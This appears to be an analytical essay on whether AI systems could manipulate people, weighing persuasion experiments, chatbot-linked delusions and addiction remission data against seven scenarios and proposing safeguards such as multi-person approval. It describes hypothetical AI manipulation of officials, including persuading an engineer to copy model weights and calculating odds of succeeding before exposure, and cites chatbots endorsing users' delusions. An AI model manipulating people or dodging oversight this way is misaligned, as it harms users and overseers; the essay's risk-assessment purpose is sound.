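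*Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025) tested chatbots designed to collect personal details. Two styles of chatbot appeared to collect the most, but people distrusted them and gave some false answers. A style based on reciprocity collected more than a harmless chatbot, and people rarely gave it false information. A system designed to collect accurate personal details may therefore work best when people don't notice its purpose.

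### What "superhuman" means in these experiments

"Superhuman" can mean better than an ordinary person, better than experts, or able to persuade anyone of anything. Several of the experiments did not compare AI with people.

| Experiment | Source | AI compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political opinions, 2025 | Hackenburg and colleagues | No persuasion | Persuasive, but no human comparison |
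| Political opinions, 2026 | Hackenburg and colleagues | Ordinary people, canvassers and elite debaters | Better than experts in text |
| Donations of up to £1 | Hackenburg and colleagues | Professional fundraisers | Better than experts |
| Petitions | Hackenburg and colleagues | A neutral conversation | Persuasive, but no human comparison |
| Conspiracy theories | Costello and colleagues | AI arguing the other side | About equal on average |
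| Choice of book | Salvi and colleagues | A search engine | Much better than search placement |
| Imaginary savings | Akbulut and colleagues | Cards with written arguments | Better than the cards |
| Secrets | Gausen | No human scores given | "Superhuman", by an unknown margin |

None of these systems could persuade every person of every position. In the experiments against debaters and other human persuaders, 48% of the people who initially opposed a position supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human. That is a large effect for a conversation of about 14 minutes, but just over half of the opponents remained unconvinced. The positions were ordinary policy proposals that many sensible people support. No experiment has shown that AI can talk most people into something that would clearly ruin them, and researchers could not ethically run one.

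### Why the effects may be smaller in ordinary life

Participants in these experiments were paid for their attention. Few people choose to spend 15 minutes arguing with an AI about housing policy, so a political campaign would struggle to reproduce the results. Differences in a message's reach usually matter more than differences in its persuasiveness. Hackenburg and colleagues also suggest that human psychology may set a hard limit on persuasion, although their experiments did not establish where it lies.

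Few signs of large effects have appeared so far. The UK AI Security Institute reports little evidence that anyone is using conversational AI to persuade people maliciously at scale. According to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute also found that in real-world settings AI may not increase belief in misinformation any more than internet search does.

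The point about attention is a strong answer to the fear that a chatbot could win elections by debating strangers, but a much weaker one when people already use the chatbot for advice or company, because it already has their attention. Such a chatbot might also be more persuasive than a stranger, but the experiments did not test this.

### Leaving a religious movement

Experiments last minutes, but people can hold beliefs for years, so demanding religious movements provide a longer record. In the 1970s, many parents and journalists thought the Unification Church, whose members they called Moonies, brainwashed recruits at residential workshops. The sociologist Eileen Barker tested this idea in *The Making of a Moonie* (1984) by following more than 1,000 people who attended workshops in the London area in 1979.

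About 90% of the people who attended did not join, and most of those who joined left within two years, so fewer than one in 20 attendees were still members two years after joining. A half-life of less than two years implies that at least 29% of members left each year, compared with 16% for cocaine dependence.

This is good evidence that people can resist indoctrination by human methods. But full-time members lived communally and spent long days raising money, so they could easily see what they were giving up, and many had families and careers to go back to. People would not have the same reasons to abandon a belief that only affected how they voted every few years.

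### Staying in a fraud

Fraud can last for years when its victims don't see their losses. Bernard Madoff, an American financier, sent his clients statements of steady profits that he had made up. Clients who trusted the statements saw no losses, and the fraud lasted well over a decade. It collapsed in December 2008 because the financial crisis led clients to ask for more money than he had. By then the statements showed about $65 billion, nearly all of it fictitious.

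Frauds that begin with a friendship or romance are closer to what an AI system might do. The fraudster often spends weeks winning a person's trust before suggesting an investment in cryptocurrency, and a fake website then shows the money growing. In 2024, the US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) began to contact people it believed were in the middle of such frauds. It had reached more than 4,000 by early 2025, and about three-quarters of them did not know they were being defrauded. The proportion would be lower among all victims, because people who had discovered the fraud were less likely to still be paying.

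### Delusions in long chatbot conversations

Some people have developed delusions during long conversations with chatbots, which journalists call "AI psychosis". *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analyzed 185 reports of harm, 95 from users and 90 from relatives, partners and others. Delusions were clear in 102. The most common delusion was that the AI was conscious, and in about half of these cases the chatbot had endorsed the person's beliefs. About a third of the 185 reports mentioned earlier mental illness, but only 5.9% mentioned earlier psychosis.

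Only 13.0% of the reports described compulsive use, while 40.5% described a loss of insight, meaning the person could not see that anything was wrong. Both figures may be too low because short reports leave things out. Still, they suggest that many of these people were not struggling to stop, because they saw no reason to.

Other cases look more like dependence. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined the conversations of 19 users who exchanged some 391,000 messages with chatbots, an average of more than 20,000 each. About half of the logs involved homemade scientific theories, such as a method of traveling faster than light. *DelusionEval* (2026) replayed parts of 18 users' conversations to current chatbots and found that the chatbots still behaved in ways associated with delusional spirals.

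None of these studies shows how common the problem is, because they started with people who had already been harmed. The closest figure to a rate is OpenAI's 2025 estimate, cited in *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026), that 0.07% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. The estimate doesn't separate delusions that developed through the conversations from existing illness. The World Health Organization estimates that about one person in 300 has schizophrenia, almost five times that share, so this many users could show such signs even if ChatGPT had never made anyone ill.

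We also don't know how many people recover from these delusions. Users who report their own delusions as a harm have presumably regained some insight, so at least a few do recover. Those who still believe that their chatbot is conscious have no reason to answer a survey about harm, and researchers will hear about them only if a relative answers instead.

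## Which AI manipulation scenarios survive the remission evidence?

Manipulation can do harm without making anyone dependent, for example by swaying a vote, prompting a fraudulent payment or causing a delusion. How much reassurance recovery from addiction offers therefore depends on how many people a manipulator needs to influence, for how long, and with how much control over what they do. AI developers have begun to define the kinds of manipulation that worry them, and their definitions rarely require lasting control.

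### How developers and official reports define the risk

Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to the risks for which it sets a "critical capability level", the point at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. The current *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2026) covers models that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings, where severe harm can reasonably be expected. The company calls this threshold exploratory and may change it substantially. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that its tests measure how well a model changes minds and how often it tries manipulative tactics.

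The framework recommends the same protection against theft for a highly manipulative model as for one that could help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, but less than for one that could automate AI research. Its reasons are that manipulation does harm more slowly and that society can defend itself. These reasons fit mass dependence, but a model that talked one official into a bad decision could do harm within hours. The framework also has a lower warning level for biological and similar weapons, where harm would be significant but not severe, but no such level for manipulation. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent review, notes that the company still relies on its own judgment, with limited accountability to outsiders.

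OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from 2023, included persuasion among the risks it tracked. The highest threshold was a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the tracked risks in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), on the grounds that it did not meet the company's criteria for severe harm. OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), presented the new version as a sharper focus on the risks that matter most. Fortune (2025) quoted Shyam Krishna of the research organization RAND Europe, who thought OpenAI might now regard persuasion as a problem for society and regulators. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, agreed that many kinds of persuasion need a response from society but thought OpenAI should still track the risk.

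OpenAI addressed manipulation again in May 2026 in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with Californian and European rules. The framework lists influence operations, election interference and other campaigns to manipulate public opinion. It sets capability tiers for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but not for manipulation. OpenAI would rather address manipulation by monitoring released models than by testing them beforehand. The Preparedness Framework may also change again. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was rewriting it, although the reason was a model's skill at cyberattacks.

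The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, discusses manipulation mainly as a malicious use of AI and covers reliance on AI separately, as a risk to human autonomy. It finds good laboratory evidence that AI changes people's beliefs, but little evidence that AI manipulation is widespread in the real world or more effective there than manipulation by humans. It says the risk could rise sharply as people become more dependent on AI, or level off because manipulating people is harder outside the laboratory.

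None of these definitions requires control that lasts for years. Even OpenAI's old threshold, which comes closest to a claim about the limits of human resistance, concerns a single act. Remission data can't show whether almost anyone would commit such an act, because they describe what happens after people become dependent.

### Seven scenarios

The table lists what each scenario requires. Remission data weaken a scenario if it requires more people to stay captured than usual, or requires them to stay captured for longer. The data do not weaken a scenario that would work even with ordinary rates of recovery, and they do not apply if the harm comes from something other than a condition that people recover from in this way.

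| Scenario | People needed | Time needed | Steering needed | Effect of remission data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting control of nearly everyone through words and images | Nearly all | Decades | Precise | Weaken it strongly |
| Mass compulsive use | A large minority at any one time | Years, though individuals can come and go | Only toward more use | Weaken lifelong capture, but not high numbers |
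| Brief influence on a few people with authority | One to ten | Minutes to weeks | Very precise | Leave it alone |
| Small shifts across an electorate | Under 1% of voters in a close race | Until the vote | One choice | Do not apply |
| Severe harm to a susceptible minority | No minimum | Weeks can be enough | None | Leave it alone |
| Slow loss of independence | Most people and institutions | Decades | None | Mostly do not apply |
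| Control through drugs or brain devices | Any number | As long as the supply or device lasts | Crude | Do not apply while someone else controls the supply |

### One month and four years

Most of these judgments follow from simple arithmetic. With cocaine's four-year half-life, the chance that a captured person is still captured after *t* years is 2^(−t/4). If ten people get free independently, the chance that all of them are still captured is that number to the tenth power.

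| Time since capture | One particular person | All of ten people | At least one of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 98.6% | 87% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 year | 84% | 18% | Over 99.9% |
| 4 years | 50% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 20 years | 3% | Practically zero | 27% |

A plan that needs all ten people for four years will almost certainly fail, but recovery will hardly affect a plan that needs one person for a month. Even if the half-life were only one year, about the same as for compulsions in Parkinson's patients who stop taking dopamine agonists, 94% of captured people would still be captured after 30 days.

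The result for long plans is less certain because it depends on the half-life. With nicotine's half-life of 30 years, the chance that all ten people were still captured after four years would be about 40%. Some long plans would therefore be feasible for an AI system that could make itself as hard to quit as cigarettes.

The ten people may also not get free independently. If they could only get free together, such as when a newspaper exposed the manipulation, there would be a 50% chance that all ten were still captured after four years and a 50% chance that none were. So exposure is a much greater threat than individual recovery to a manipulator who needs only one of the ten. The calculation also starts with people who are already captured, so it doesn't measure how hard it is to capture them.

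### Lasting control of nearly everyone

The remission evidence counts most against the scenario in which an AI system controls almost the whole population for decades through what it shows and tells them. In the two-state model, a system can keep 99% of people captured only if free people become captured at 99 times the rate that captured people get free. If people got free at the rate they recover from cocaine addiction, the system would have to recapture them within about three weeks, on average. At the recovery rate for nicotine, it would have about five months.

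No known influence that works through words and images comes close to holding 99% of people. Even the Unification Church kept fewer than one in 20 workshop attendees for two years. If an AI system held 99% of the world's population, some 80 million people would still be free, and they could help others to leave, which the model doesn't include.

The evidence doesn't rule out the scenario, because it comes from products found through a much weaker search than an advanced AI system could carry out. But anyone who predicts this outcome has to explain how AI would both greatly increase the capture rate and keep the exit rate low for nearly everyone at once.

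The scenario is also an inefficient route to power. A system able to control nearly everyone could presumably start with a few hundred people in governments, armies and AI companies, and might then not need to control anyone else.

### Mass compulsive use

A company that wants compulsive users needs a certain number of them, but it doesn't matter which people they are. If users recovered at the rate seen with cocaine, a product would have to make about 4.3% of people who aren't dependent become dependent each year to keep 20% of the population dependent. At the recovery rate for nicotine, 0.6% would be enough.

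Smoking shows that individual recovery does not always prevent mass use. About 42% of American adults smoked in 1965, even though most people who become dependent on nicotine eventually stop. Health warnings, taxes and bans on smoking in public places took half a century to reduce that share to little more than one in ten.

Remission data therefore weaken only the claim that most compulsive users of an AI product would stay compulsive for life. They don't rule out a large number of people being compulsive users at the same time. No one knows whether AI products can turn 4% of people who aren't compulsive users into compulsive users each year.

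A company that sells subscriptions or advertising only needs people to use its product more. A manipulator with another goal would also need users to act on what the system told them. Attached users may be more willing to do so, but nobody has measured how much more.

### Brief influence on a few people with authority

Recovery rates are irrelevant when the manipulator needs very precise control over one act and no control afterward. For example, an engineer might copy a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model), a bank employee might release a payment, or a minister might sign an order. Each can do something irreversible in minutes.

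Some experiments suggest that AI could influence such decisions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one in which 108 people had 30 minutes to work through realistic tasks based on 40,000-word documents, with $30 at stake. AI sabotage raised their error rate by 40 percentage points. People in authority often depend on others to summarize documents they have no time to read, so this experiment may be closer to their situation than a debate about politics. But it didn't compare AI with human saboteurs, and the participants had no colleagues to consult. The report also cites an estimate from outside the laboratory that complaints written by AI were 9 percentage points more likely to win compensation than those written by people. The stakes there were small, though, and writing a clear complaint isn't manipulation.

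A manipulator can also choose among targets. If an AI system had a 5% chance of persuading any one official and could approach 60 of them, it would have a 95% chance of persuading at least one. But officials who refuse may report the attempt. If each refusal had a 10% chance of exposing the plan, and the system approached officials one at a time, its chance of succeeding before being exposed would be 0.05/(0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10), or about 34%. Doubling the chance of exposure would lower this to about 21%. Against this kind of plan, whether people report strange requests matters far more than whether they would eventually change their minds.

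### Small shifts across an electorate

George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the US presidency, by 537 votes in 2000. A manipulator can change the result of a close election by changing very few minds, and the change only has to last until those people vote.

Suppose an AI assistant discusses an election with 30% of voters and 2% of those switch from one side to the other. They make up 0.6% of all voters, but they move the margin by 1.2 percentage points because one side loses each vote and the other gains it. Nobody has shown that an assistant can change the votes of 2% of the people it talks to. The large effects in experiments were on policy questions, and people usually hold their choice of party more firmly.

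Remission data do not apply to voters persuaded by an AI, because these voters have no dependence to recover from. The relevant evidence is how fast persuasion fades. If about 40% of the effect survives for a month, a conversation a month before the vote has to be two and a half times as persuasive as one on the day to have the same effect. This fading limits a campaign that can reach voters only once, but not an assistant that they consult every day.

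AI campaigns appear to have had little effect, which is the strongest evidence against this scenario. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI companies that investigated influence operations found little sign that people widely shared their content, and AI generated only about 1% of what social media platforms flagged as misleading.

A manipulator can reach voters much more easily by controlling a tool they already use. In another experiment cited in the report, 1,506 people spent about five minutes writing about social media with suggestions from a biased AI system. Their beliefs shifted by 13 percentage points, and fewer than 30% noticed the bias. The kind of monitoring OpenAI prefers could reveal an outside group using a model to run a campaign, but it would be less likely to reveal a slight bias in the model itself, since no user would be doing anything unusual.

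### Severe harm to a susceptible minority

An AI product can do serious harm even if nearly everyone who uses it is fine. If it had a billion users and severely harmed one in 10,000 of them each year, it would have 100,000 victims annually. Most of them might recover, but some could die by suicide first, and recovery may not restore a marriage or lost savings.

The remission data don't count against this scenario, and in one respect they support it. Most people who become dependent on cocaine stop within a few years, but about one in twenty is still dependent after more than two decades, so a high average recovery rate is compatible with a minority who do very badly.

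The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research suggesting that people with existing vulnerabilities use AI more heavily, and that chatbots might amplify delusions in people already prone to them. It finds no clear evidence that chatbots cause any particular mental health problem. Much of the harm could therefore be existing illness getting worse, which is harder to count than new illness.

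Standard tests may also miss it. In a study the report describes, researchers trained language models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, but they scored about as well on standard tests as more reliable models.

Developers' thresholds fit this scenario poorly. The severe harms in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* include more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. A hundred suicides after a hundred separate conversations might not count as one incident, even if the same feature of the same model caused them all.

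### Slow loss of independence

In 2025, Kulveit and colleagues described a danger they call gradual disempowerment, in which people lose control of their societies without any AI system having to seize it. Governments, companies and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people as workers, taxpayers and citizens. As AI takes over more of this work, institutions have less reason to serve people's interests. For example, a state that lives on taxes from AI companies can ignore citizens who no longer earn much. AI also gives states more influence over what people believe, which makes it harder for citizens to organize against the change. Each loss of influence makes the next more likely, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that the result could be permanent.

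People who stop using a drug usually notice the harm it does them and have something else to turn to. Neither may be true of people who use AI. The harm is spread across society over many years, and a person who gives up AI is at a disadvantage to those who keep using it. A lawyer who stops, for example, may lose clients to one who doesn't. Remission data describe people whose lives improved when they quit, so they are little guide to whether people would quit something that benefits them.

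*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by the AI company Anthropic, looked for early signs of people handing their judgment to AI. The researchers used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's view of reality, let the AI make the user's moral judgments, or let it make decisions that depend on the user's own values.

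Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorting reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of them. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software. Some users repeatedly asked the chatbot to write their messages to a romantic partner and appeared to send them unchanged.

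Signs of actual harm were even rarer. Users appeared to have adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and to have acted against their own values in 0.018%. Sharma and colleagues think these rates are probably minimums, because someone who later regrets following a chatbot's advice may never return to say so.

User ratings suggest which harms people notice. In a separate sample of rated conversations, those with signs that the user had adopted a false belief got a larger share of positive ratings than average, while those with signs that the user had acted against their own values got a much smaller share. People may realize that a message they sent did not sound like them, especially if the recipient reacts badly, but someone with a false belief thinks it is true. The first condition for quitting, noticing the harm, therefore seems more likely to hold for actions than for beliefs.

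The study has several weaknesses as evidence of disempowerment. It mostly measures risk rather than harm, and asking for advice is often sensible. The classifications are imperfect, and other chatbots may behave differently. The researchers also couldn't follow individuals from one conversation to the next. If severe risks of distorting reality occurred at random, someone with 300 conversations a year would have about a 20% chance of at least one. If they were concentrated in a few users, far fewer people would be affected, but each much more heavily.

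Among conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe risks became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but the reason is unclear. People may have been deferring to AI more, they may have become more open about their problems, or different people may have been giving ratings.

Sharma and colleagues suggest how such conversations could lead to the wider danger. Before AI systems compete with people directly, teams of people and AI will compete with people working without AI. If the teams win because they are faster, and their human members mostly approve what the AI proposes, the economy may reflect human values less and less. This is plausible, but a rate of 0.018% in one company's chats is weak evidence that it has begun.

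*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the Alignment Forum, challenges the later steps of the argument. It argues that people would still own capital when their work was no longer worth anything, could tax AI systems' earnings, and would still decide, as consumers, which culture succeeded. The notes conclude that the most convincing versions of the argument either depend on AI systems with the wrong goals or end with a few people holding power over everyone else. Their rough guess is that a scenario in which all humans lose power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either.

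One of the objections, which closely resembles the argument from recovery, is that people whom AI exploits would visibly do badly and lose status, so others would copy those who used AI in ways that helped them flourish. This is a reasonable prediction about compulsive use of a companion chatbot. It works less well for reliance on AI at work, because the people who hand over the most decisions may earn more and gain status, and others would then copy their reliance.

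Defenders of the argument reply that even well-aligned AI would mostly serve companies and governments, which may care less about people's interests than they appear to. The notes describe a version in which competition among about 20 AI companies leads people to prefer systems that flatter them and play down the danger.

According to the notes, a gradual problem also leaves time to respond, which is a fair reason not to treat gradual disempowerment as more urgent than a sudden seizure of power. But the response to smoking was slow even though doctors could count the deaths, and there is no agreed way to measure lost influence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the wider effects of weakened individual autonomy highly speculative. Remission data neither support the gradual disempowerment scenario nor provide much evidence against it.

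### Control through drugs or brain devices

An AI system could try to persuade people to take a drug or accept an implant, or help a government impose one. Remission data from ordinary drug users are then a poor guide, because those users could stop taking the drug, unlike someone whose employer or government controlled the dose.

Known drugs would still be crude tools, since a manipulator couldn't choose which compulsion a dopamine agonist produced. The evidence on electrodes is too limited to predict what a better device would do. Withholding a drug from a dependent person would give more precise control, but that is coercion rather than manipulation, and people have done it without AI.

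Practical obstacles are a better reason to doubt this scenario in the near future. Someone has to manufacture and distribute a drug, and surgeons have to implant electrodes one patient at a time. Both are easier to notice than a change in a chatbot's replies. But a person has to agree to an implant only once, so brief persuasion could have an effect that lasts as long as the device works.

### Safeguards

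Teaching people to recognize manipulation is probably not enough. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds little evidence that education about AI reduces manipulation, and people who know AI well are just as likely as others to be deceived. Labels on AI-generated content have not proved effective either. This is a reason to favor safeguards that also protect people who have noticed nothing wrong.

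Making it easy to quit helps most against mass compulsive use, because if people quit at a higher rate, fewer are using compulsively at any one time. Companies could let users cancel in one step, take their conversation history with them and say goodbye without getting a message that pleads with them to stay. Regulators could check whether heavy users can leave as easily as light ones.

Being able to quit an AI system is of little use to people who have nothing to turn to instead. In conversations that showed moderate or severe reliance on Claude, Sharma and colleagues found that about a quarter of users had no working support from other people. For them, friends, affordable therapy or a club that meets on weekday evenings may matter more than a cancel button. Similarly, a hospital or ministry can give up an AI system only if some of its staff can still do the work without it. The *International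 AI Safety Report 2026* mentions "reliance drills", in which an organization tests whether its employees have come to depend on AI too much. Such drills take time, and workers who find AI useful will resent them. They are easier to justify in a control room than in a marketing department.

Cooling-off periods work against brief persuasion but do little against dependence. After 30 days, roughly 60% of the effect of one political conversation has faded, whereas a captured person has a 98.6% chance of still being captured. A compulsory delay would therefore be useful before a large transfer of savings or an irreversible official order. It works only if the person stops discussing the decision with the same AI system during the delay, and preferably discusses it with someone else. In an emergency, there may be no time for a delay.

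The best protection for grave decisions is to require several people to agree. Suppose an AI system has a 10% chance of persuading any one official. If any one of ten officials can approve an action, the system's chance of getting approval is 65%. If approval requires any three of the ten, the chance falls to 7%, and if it requires three particular officials, the chance is 0.1%. OpenAI already lists approval by several people among its controls on access to model weights.

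These figures assume that the officials decide independently. If all three ask the same AI model to summarize the same long document, one misleading summary could persuade them all. If that happened in one case out of twenty, the risk could not fall below 5%, however many signatures the rules required. At least one of the officials should therefore read the original documents and decide without AI.
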